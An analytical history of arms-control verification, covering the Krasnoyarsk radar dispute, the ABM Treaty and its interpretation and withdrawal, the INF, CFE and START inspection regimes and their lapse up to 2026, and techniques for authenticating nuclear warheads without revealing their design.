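In July 1983 American analysts found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) placed it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across Soviet territory. By comparing it with similar radars, the analysts estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. American satellites had missed it all that time, even though the receiver building was to be 86 metres high.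 The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) attributed this to cloud and the long Arctic night.

The late discovery did less damage than it might have, because the radar was not due to start working until about 1987. Since the treaty limited radars, which take years to build, the United States still had several years to respond even though its satellites had missed the construction for two years.

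The photographs also gave evidence of the radar's purpose. Soviet early-warning radars leaned back at 20 degrees, which suited them to watching the sky near the horizon. The radars near Moscow that handled battle management, which means assigning interceptors to warheads, leaned back at 25 degrees, and one intended to guide the interceptors leaned back at 30. The Krasnoyarsk antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, so the analysts judged that the radar was for early warning. The treaty allowed early-warning radars, but not at that location. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have been legal anywhere.

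In public, American officials stressed a worse possibility, that the radar could direct a missile defence covering much of Soviet Asia. Some intelligence analysts doubted it. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that the site would be easy to attack, which limited its value for a missile defence. The fear was still reasonable, because planners could not rule out that the Soviet Union would add more radars and a stock of hidden interceptors.

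Soviet documents have since settled most of the question. In a reference note from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Communist Party Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon draws on a memoir by two Soviet arms-control experts to explain the choice of site. A legal location in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred to save money and rely on the cover story about satellites.

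American officials could not agree on a response. The Pentagon wanted to commit "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted the matter settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted more precise wording in future treaties. The agency's director said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

The Soviet Union gave way slowly over its radar at Krasnoyarsk. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, took members of Congress to the site in September 1987 and let them take more than a thousand photographs. In October Mikhail Gorbachev offered to suspend construction for a year, but the secretary of state, George Shultz, replied that the Soviets had to dismantle the radar. A month later, a memorandum by six senior Soviet officials, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating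 to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, proposed giving up the radar if the United States gave up two of its own, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The Soviets considered those radars illegal because they stood outside American territory, while the United States maintained that it was only modernising older radars there. As a last resort, the officials would remove the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

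They got neither, and in September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. The radar never operated, and the Soviets took it down in the early 1990s.

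Verification caught the violation, and the treaty gave the Americans a definite rule to cite. But six years passed between the discovery and the Soviet promise to dismantle the radar, and for most of that time the Soviet Union's refusal had few consequences. Krepon argues that the Soviet position changed because Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar stood in the way. Detecting the violation was useful because Washington could withhold a treaty that Moscow had come to want.

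### Could the two sides test new kinds of defence?

In March 1983, a few months before the discovery, Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative explored lasers and other weapons, many of them meant for use in space. The treaty banned testing space-based defences, but under an agreed statement attached to it, the two sides would discuss limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles".

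Under the traditional reading, a state could test a laser at a fixed site on land but not in orbit, and could not deploy it anywhere without amending the treaty. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted testing and development of such systems and ruled out only deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, called this broader reading "fully justified" by the text and the negotiating history. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record and concluded the opposite.

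The case for the traditional reading was stronger. The ban on space-based systems contained no exception for new technology, and all but one of the American negotiators rejected Sofaer's reading. In 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the limits set by the traditional reading.

Paul Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, was the exception among the negotiators, but even he warned against relying on the broad reading too soon. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum written the day after McFarlane's broadcast, he pointed out that the treaty's exemption for satellite-tracking radars did not restrict their location. The American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty. If the United States read sentences in isolation when it wanted to test lasers, the Soviet Union could do the same to justify its radar.

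Nitze and the delegation's former legal adviser, John Rhinelander, later agreed that the dispute between broad and narrow readings was not the central issue. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rhinelander said the real issue was what counted as a component. A device that assisted a radar was legal, but one that could replace it was not. As designers improved an infrared sensor, it might go from assisting a radar to being able to replace one, and a photograph would not show when this happened.

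### Disarmament, stability or advantage

The treaty's supporters wanted different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims and traces each to a belief about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and the attitudes they foster want disarmament. Others blame weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and they want stability, which for nuclear weapons means leaving both sides open to retaliation. A third group blames aggressive states and wants limits that favour peaceful ones.

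Supporters of the ABM Treaty usually argue that it promoted stability, because if neither side can build a national shield, neither needs extra missiles to get through one, and both can accept limits on offensive weapons. The two governments linked defensive and offensive limits in 1972, when they agreed that SALT I, which limited missile launchers, could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. In 1989 the Soviet Union said that it would treat American tests beyond the ABM Treaty's traditional limits as grounds for leaving the planned treaty on strategic reductions, which the two sides signed in 1991.

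Maurer shows that senior American officials also wanted an advantage. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet one. But Congress was reluctant to fund it. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase of the twelve-site plan, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that the full system would not be built soon, and began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had allowed the United States. When Congress later looked more willing, they tried to get four American sites for each Soviet one. Nixon eventually settled for equal limits because the Soviets would accept nothing else.

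The treaty gave Laird and Packard much of what they wanted. It let the United States keep a working site, its test ranges and its research, and withdraw on six months' notice. To keep these options, the Americans did not seek a total ban, which would have been easier to verify. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating in exchange.

Maurer has good evidence of what these officials intended, but it doesn't establish that the United States gained the advantage they hoped for. He suggests that the treaty stalled the Soviet programme while American technology advanced. But Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Soviet work on defences had barely slowed after 1972. The Soviet Union did stay within its one permitted site, so the treaty restrained deployment much more clearly than research. The Senate's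 split also makes it harder to attribute American restraint to verification, because Congress might have refused the other sites anyway.

Critics of the stability argument point out that offensive arsenals grew after the treaty. SALT I left each side free to put more warheads on each missile, and by 1990 each had more than 11,000 strategic warheads, several times the number the Soviet Union had when it signed. The United States had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to get through a Soviet missile shield, yet it kept adding them after the treaty removed that prospect. Supporters reply that a race between shields and missiles would have produced even more warheads. That is plausible but untestable. The record supports a more modest claim, that limiting defences made later cuts easier to agree on once both governments wanted them.

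### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s, many who had valued the treaty as a way to buy time thought missile-defence technology was ready. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, published by The American Presidency Project, he said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting its people against terrorists and "rogue state" missiles, and that the hostility behind it had gone. The formal notice had to name "extraordinary events". According to the Arms Control Association, it cited states and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and said some had shown they would use such weapons against the United States.

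Opponents of withdrawal argued that the treaty was not yet holding back missile defence. A commentary published by PBS noted that the planned defences still needed years of development, and predicted that leaving would bring down the agreements on offensive weapons and then weaken the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* made the more basic objection that Article I forbade a defence of the whole country, however few missiles it was meant to stop. Heritage was right about the text. A defence against North Korea would have to cover all fifty states, which the treaty would have prohibited however much testing was done first.

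The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the United States put interceptors in Alaska and California. By 2017 it had 44, fewer than the hundred the treaty had allowed at a single site. But it mattered more to a rival that no agreement now limited the number.

Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a heavy missile, a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed.

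This argument has some merit. Russia's parliament had warned in a law of April 2000, reproduced in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), that an American exit would be grounds for leaving START II. Several of the new weapons also make most sense as ways around missile defences, since a glider or an underwater drone avoids interceptors designed to hit warheads in space.

But Putin said at the time that the withdrawal was a mistake, though not a threat, because Russia could already overcome missile defences (PBS, 2001). Some of the programmes were older than the decision. Soviet engineers had begun work on a glider in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force, and Russia's ageing heavy missiles needed replacing whatever Washington did. The two countries also agreed on further cuts in deployed warheads in 2002 and 2010, so the collapse the treaty's defenders had predicted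 did not come then. Fear of American defences probably did shape Russia's new weapons, but that fear began with Reagan's programme and did not depend on the treaty's end.

China was never a party to the treaty, but it had more to lose from American withdrawal. It had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States in 2001, so even a small missile defence system could threaten its ability to retaliate, and it had sharply opposed American plans to withdraw, according to RFE/RL (2001). Its arsenal grew slowly for most of the next two decades, and the rapid expansion, with more than 300 new missile silos, became visible only around 2021. This delay makes the withdrawal itself a weak explanation for the expansion. The possibility of a much larger American system is a better explanation, but China had also grown far richer and was preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, so it might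 well have wanted more missiles anyway.

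## Inspections from 1986 to 2026: how verified steps followed one another and then lapsed

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences without allowing inspectors into either country. Between 1986 and 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to admit inspectors, first to watch military exercises, then to count missiles, and finally to check its tanks and long-range nuclear forces. This period is probably the best evidence that one verified step encourages the next. Most of these arrangements have since ended, the last of the nuclear ones in February 2026.

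### Exercises

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an invasion. In 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia shortly before invading it. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 was meant to make it harder to disguise preparations for an invasion as an exercise.

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) required 35 states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They could not hold one with more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced it over a year ahead. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, even if it disputed the reasons. Four inspectors could spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air,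 with their own cameras and binoculars.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and each state could keep inspectors out of its military installations, ships and vehicles. Inspectors could see whether a large force had assembled without learning much about its equipment, which made the arrangement easier for both sides to accept.

Agreement still took hard negotiation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to announce exercises above 18,000 troops, while Western governments wanted a threshold of 6,000. The Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, also refused to let inspectors check every troop movement outside a garrison.

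*1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that Warsaw Pact countries had announced 31 exercises for 1987 besides the first one that Western observers attended. The United States tested the inspection rule that year near Minsk. The Soviets had declared an exercise of 15,000 men, too small to require observers, but units from two divisions were taking part and American intelligence suspected a larger force (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviets let the inspectors in. In 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document (Hansard, 1989).

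Czechoslovak officers complained that West Germany was shrinking its divisional exercises to 10,000–12,000 men to avoid announcing them. If so, West Germany was avoiding scrutiny, but the smaller exercises near the border were also some comfort to its neighbours.

### Missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter counts 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed by May 1991.

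The gap in warheads was even wider. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and each of the other missiles carried one, so the Soviet missiles could have delivered about 3,150 warheads and the American ones 846. But neither side had to destroy its warheads, which crews removed before destroying the missiles.

The treaty provided for several kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | What the inspectors did | Scale |
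|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted missiles, launchers and equipment at declared sites | About 160 sites in July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched crews crush, burn, cut up or blow up missiles | Until May 1991 |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site no longer held banned equipment | 133 Soviet and 31 American sites |
| Short-notice | Flew in, then named the declared or former site they wanted to see | 20 a year for three years, 15 for five and 10 for five |
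| Factory gate | Lived beside a missile plant and checked what left it | Up to 30 inspectors at one plant in each country |

By the end of May 1991, American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams 230. They visited only sites the host had declared, so they might have missed a missile hidden in a forest. The ban on flight tests made such a missile less useful, because tests are hard to hide from satellites and radars, and an army gradually loses confidence in a missile it can't test.

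Monitoring the factory gates caused the most trouble. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. American inspectors could not enter the plant, but any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through one gate, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. They could also look inside eight missile canisters a year.

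They also had an X-ray machine, CargoScan. The treaty let the SS-25 have one stage that looked like an SS-20 stage from the outside, provided the two stages were not interchangeable. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the two missiles' first stages as identical, which goes further than the treaty's wording. CargoScan measured the second stage, which according to Richter differed in length between the two missiles by only a few centimetres.

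In March 1990 Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures for CargoScan, the X-ray machine, and sent three missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them. The secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported fears in Washington that conservatives would use the incident against new treaties. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant working out new procedures, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was a good result for the treaty, because the two governments settled the dispute and both kept their inspections.

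### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Soviet crews kept both SS-20 and SS-25 missiles in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. They could not ask to open every canister, because the SS-25 was a legal weapon and details of its design were secret.

The neutron test described earlier solved this, because an SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern outside the canister from an SS-25's one. An official American history, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, describes the procedure:

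1. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and measured the fast neutrons outside the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. On later inspections, the team measured each canister from outside while the Soviets watched. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it was further off, the Soviets had to open the canister.
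4. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The random check dealt with a weakness in the neutron test. The detector responded to warheads, so an SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed as an SS-25. The Soviets could not know which canister the Americans would choose, so hiding even a few SS-20s this way would have been a considerable risk.

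### Tanks and strategic weapons

In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set equal limits on NATO and Warsaw Pact weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, so it had to cut much more. Inspectors from both sides counted what remained and watched more than 50,000 pieces of equipment being destroyed.

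Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It then claimed that three of its army divisions belonged to the navy and did not count. NATO governments held up ratification until Moscow backed down in June 1991.

A month later the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 strategic warheads, as counted under agreed rules. It provided for a dozen kinds of inspection, many adapted from the INF Treaty.

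### Which concessions were informative?

In five years the Soviet Union had gone from resisting inspectors to admitting them routinely. Whether this should have reassured the West depends on what an aggressive Soviet government would have done in the same position. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem formally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied the model to the end of the Cold War.

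In Kydd's theory, a state doesn't know whether its rival wants only security or intends to exploit any cooperation. Both kinds of rival want to seem peaceful, so a concession builds trust only if an exploitative state would lose too much by making it. The concession must also be small enough for a peaceful state to risk, since that state can't be sure of its rival either. Reassurance is possible when peaceful states will risk more for cooperation than exploitative ones will.

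Suppose NATO thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet Union wants only security, and that if it does, it would make a certain concession nine times out of ten. How much NATO learns from the concession depends on how likely the Soviet Union would be to make it if it wanted more than security.

| Chance that an aggressive Soviet Union would make the same concession | NATO's estimate that the Soviet Union is peaceful, after seeing it |
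|---|---|
| 80% | about 33% |
| 10% | about 79% |

By this standard the Stockholm Document was weak evidence. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that the Soviet Union had given up "very little in terms of its own security" and could still do whatever it wanted with its army. The inspections did break with decades of Soviet secrecy, but a government planning a war five years ahead could have tolerated three short visits a year.

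The INF Treaty was better evidence of Soviet intentions, though weaker than it looks from the missile numbers alone. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors live beside a working missile plant. But the treaty also eliminated the American Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same European cities as the missiles it gave up. A calculating government with aggressive plans might well have accepted those terms.

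The more informative steps came later. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without demanding anything in return. An attack on Western Europe would have needed those divisions. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and with them the alliance such an attack would have depended on. It is very hard to imagine a Soviet leader doing this as a trick. Neither step was part of a verified agreement, although NATO could easily see both.

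One objection is that the Soviet economy was failing and the government badly needed the money the cuts saved, so the cuts were weaker evidence of its intentions. But the West also had less to fear from a Soviet Union that could no longer afford its army, whatever its leaders wanted.

### Did the inspections create the trust?

Richter writes that the first INF inspections increased each side's trust in the treaty and in the other's intentions. Inspectors and their escorts got on well, and the missile counts largely matched the declared data. The rival explanation is that an earlier policy change by Gorbachev's government produced both the inspections and the trust.

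The dates fit the rival explanation better. According to the State Department's history of the negotiations, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive missile inspections in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The Stockholm rules took effect only in January 1987, so inspections under them could not have influenced that decision. The two sides also agreed on the outline of START I's main limits at Reykjavik, nearly two years before the first INF inspection.

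Soviet thinking about secrecy also changed. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that earlier Soviet leaders feared openness partly because it might make their citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s the leadership decided that it needed less secrecy, which helped change its position on inspections.

The inspections had a clearer effect on how later agreements worked. START negotiators in Geneva studied how monitoring had worked at Votkinsk, and American monitoring there continued under START I. Sandia Lab News reports that the neutron detector built for INF was later used for START and New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Russian team arrived in Frankfurt to practise CFE inspections in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Without trained people and agreed procedures, the new Russian government might have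 taken years to reach this point.

The INF Treaty may also have encouraged the conventional treaty for reasons unrelated to trust. NATO had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger army, so removing the missiles gave it more reason to want limits on tanks. The evidence is therefore good that verified steps made later verification easier, but much weaker that they made either government willing to take the next step.

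### How the arrangements ended

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, added a yearly exchange of military data to the Stockholm rules. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over one another's territory with agreed types of camera. New START, signed in 2010, replaced START I and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

| Arrangement | How it ended or lapsed |
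|---|---|
| CFE (1990) | Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended theirs. |
| INF (1987) | The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. |
| Open Skies (1992) | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. |
| Vienna Document (1990) | It remains in existence, but Russia stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023. |
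| New START (2010) | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. |

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, when American inspectors no longer had any right under it to visit Russian sites. Russia denied the charge and in January 2019 put the disputed missile's canister and launcher on display. American officials did not attend, arguing that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it on the ground.

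Vladimir Putin said in 2007 that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. General Yury Baluyevsky, then head of the Russian General Staff, linked a possible withdrawal to NATO's plan for a missile shield in Europe.

The Vienna Document's history is the hardest to reconcile with the view that inspections build lasting trust. Its members averaged 90 inspections a year between 1992 and 2012. In late 2021, while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, Russian officers inspected forces in Latvia under the document. In January 2022 Russia turned away Latvian inspectors, citing the pandemic. In February it ignored Ukraine's formal request to explain its troop movements and stayed away from the emergency meeting that followed. Belarus said its joint exercise with Russia was too small to report, and on 24 February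 Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

Kydd's theory helps to explain this failure. Russia gave up little by taking part in the Vienna Document, so other governments could learn little about its plans from about thirty years of participation. Its refusals were more informative, because a government with nothing to hide could easily have shown it. But that information didn't stop the invasion, and Western governments already had satellite pictures of the troops.

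The rules are also outdated. They exempt exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops, and Russia held many of these. The original thresholds are based on numbers of soldiers and tanks, so an army that relied on drones could practise a large attack without reaching either threshold.

New START was the last of the nuclear agreements to end. American and Russian inspectors continued their visits after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which shows that verified limits can survive very bad relations. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but his government promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data.

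From then on, neither side could properly check whether the other was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads sit on each missile. Inspectors had checked this by looking at selected missiles and, as Sandia National Laboratories describes, by using neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. By 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia might at times have slightly exceeded the limit. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had made no formal agreement to do so when the treaty expired in February 2026.

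### Bad relations, cheating and war

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between states that hardly need it. Egel and Vaynman disagree, pointing out that rivals have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that trusting the other side matters less than seeing that it stands to benefit. Their main example from a tense period, INF, is an imperfect one because the Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983, there were none in 1984, and the breakthroughs came only after Gorbachev took power. New START's inspections after 2014 support their argument better, although keeping an existing agreement going through a hostile period is easier than negotiating a new one.

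They argue more convincingly that a rival's cheating need not rule out new agreements or justify leaving existing ones. The Soviet Union had broken both the 1972 treaty on missile defences and SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic weapons, and critics wanted Washington to respond before it signed anything else. Washington negotiated INF and START I anyway. Leaving an agreement over a violation can also harm the state that leaves. The United States used Open Skies flights to document Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, and could show the pictures to allies without revealing its intelligence sources. It lost this ability when it left the treaty over Russian violations.

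Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees an earlier problem in the great powers' reluctance to negotiate. It took the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Cold War leaders into negotiating, and nothing comparable has happened since. A government that seems eager for a deal also invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. Weisiger is unsure that another scare would help, since Russia might conclude that nuclear threats work.

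Arms control might make war more likely. Thomas Schelling, a founder of the field, warned in the 1960s that disarmed rivals could race to rearm in a crisis. In such a race, even a few hidden weapons would matter. In 1987 NATO's commander, General Bernard Rogers, opposed removing the American missiles from Europe because he thought it would weaken deterrence against the larger Soviet army. The war he wanted to deter never happened, but because the Soviet Union collapsed, it is impossible to know whether he was wrong about the risk.

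Critics now cite Ukraine most often. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Under a protocol to START I and later agreements, Ukraine sent them to Russia by 1996 in return for promises to respect its borders. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. But Ukraine did not control the launch codes, and it would have needed time and money to build a usable force while Moscow and Washington tried to stop it. That attempt might have led to a war in the 1990s. Still, inspectors could verify that Ukraine had given up its missiles but not that Russia would keep its promise.

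## Proving a warhead is genuine without revealing its design

New START limited the warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, but no treaty has limited those in storage. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, expect a future agreement to cover both. Inspectors would then have to check individual warheads, because a government could let them watch the dismantling of a dummy hidden in a container and keep the real weapon. But a warhead's design is among a state's most secret information. Since the 1980s, physicists have tried to build a test that shows whether a warhead is real and reveals nothing else. This work is the most developed technical attempt to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security.

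### The Black Sea experiment

In 1989 the talks on strategic weapons were stuck on ship-based nuclear cruise missiles, which often look identical to conventional ones. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), the Soviet Union argued that inspectors could verify limits on them. The United States, which was ahead in these missiles, disagreed, and its navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships. The Soviet government and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged a demonstration.

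On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, American and Soviet scientists tried seven detectors on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which had one nuclear missile on board. Three were portable and less precise than the main American detector. The table lists the other four.

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
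| Soviet neutron detectors in helicopters | Up to 76 m away | Picked up neutrons from the plutonium |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on another vessel | Alongside the cruiser | Could not separate the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Missed the warhead, though the Soviets said it had worked from 12 m in port |

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that the American detector would have worked from about 4 metres. Thick tungsten inside the launch tube could have hidden the warhead, although a simple test would have revealed the tungsten.

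They also tried to work out the warhead's design from their own data. Many designs fitted, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, so they concluded that short measurements of this kind reveal nothing sensitive. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls hearing that scientists at the American weapons laboratory at Livermore had compared the data with a library of American designs and identified the general type of weapon. He thought this harmless, but it shows how hard it is for a host to know what a measurement will reveal.

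The experiment did not lead to a verified limit. In December 1989 Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected a proposal to store ships' tactical nuclear weapons ashore, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush ordered nearly the same step, and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar pledge about a week later. Cochran writes that both countries carried out their pledges within about two years, without inspections. Verification therefore can't explain this restraint, though inspections might have made each side surer of what the other still had.

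### Attributes and templates

An inspector can test a warhead in two ways. The attribute method checks whether an object has properties that a warhead should have, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The template method records the radiation from an object that both sides accept as genuine, and compares other objects with that record.

The attribute method is simpler because nobody has to store secret data between inspections. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds also knows how much material it can remove and still pass. Suppose the threshold is 2 kilograms and each warhead contains 4. The host could take 1.9 kilograms out of every warhead without failing an inspection. After 100 inspections it would have 190 kilograms, enough for 47 new warheads.

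A template makes this much harder and can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, whose template consists of only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays within a band of energies. But the template is usually secret, so both sides have to guard it, and it is useless if the object used to make it was a fake.

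### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the agency's office for the project, explains that they considered having it confirm that objects were warheads of a particular model. They decided against this because it would have exposed more secrets and needed templates that the agency could trust. They settled for confirming three attributes:

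- The object contains plutonium.
- It has less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does.
- Its plutonium weighs more than an agreed minimum.

Measuring these produces secret data, so the instrument needed an information barrier to keep the data from the inspectors. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design:

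1. The container goes into a shielded chamber, where detectors measure its neutrons and gamma rays at the same time.
2. Simple computers without hard drives calculate the three attributes. They hold the secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
3. The instrument compares the results with the thresholds and displays only yes or no.
4. If anyone breaks into the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power and so erases the data.

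The instrument also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was on, so inspectors who had seen it work properly in open mode had some reason to trust it in secret mode.

Secrecy also made faults hard to diagnose. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in the secret mode, when the engineers couldn't see what had gone wrong. The engineers considered letting the host read error codes privately, through a one-way link meant to assure inspectors that the host wasn't tampering.

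In 2002 the three parties reported that no technical problem stood in the way. Shea blames what followed on politics, as the Bush and Putin administrations supported the project less than their predecessors had. But the technical verdict was generous, since Shea himself listed the authentication of the instruments as unresolved in a later talk, described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Yan and Glaser add that Russia decided to store plutonium at its new Mayak site only after converting it into unclassified forms, so nobody needed the barrier there. Russian scientists demonstrated a complete instrument to a joint audience at Sarov in June 2009.

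### Can both sides trust the instrument?

The host has to check that an information barrier leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to check that nobody has rigged it, which they call authentication. A host could hide a circuit that shows a green light for any container with a certain barcode, and an inspector could hide a chip that stores the secret data for later. The inspector could look for tampering by taking the instrument apart after a measurement, but that is when the host has most reason to refuse.

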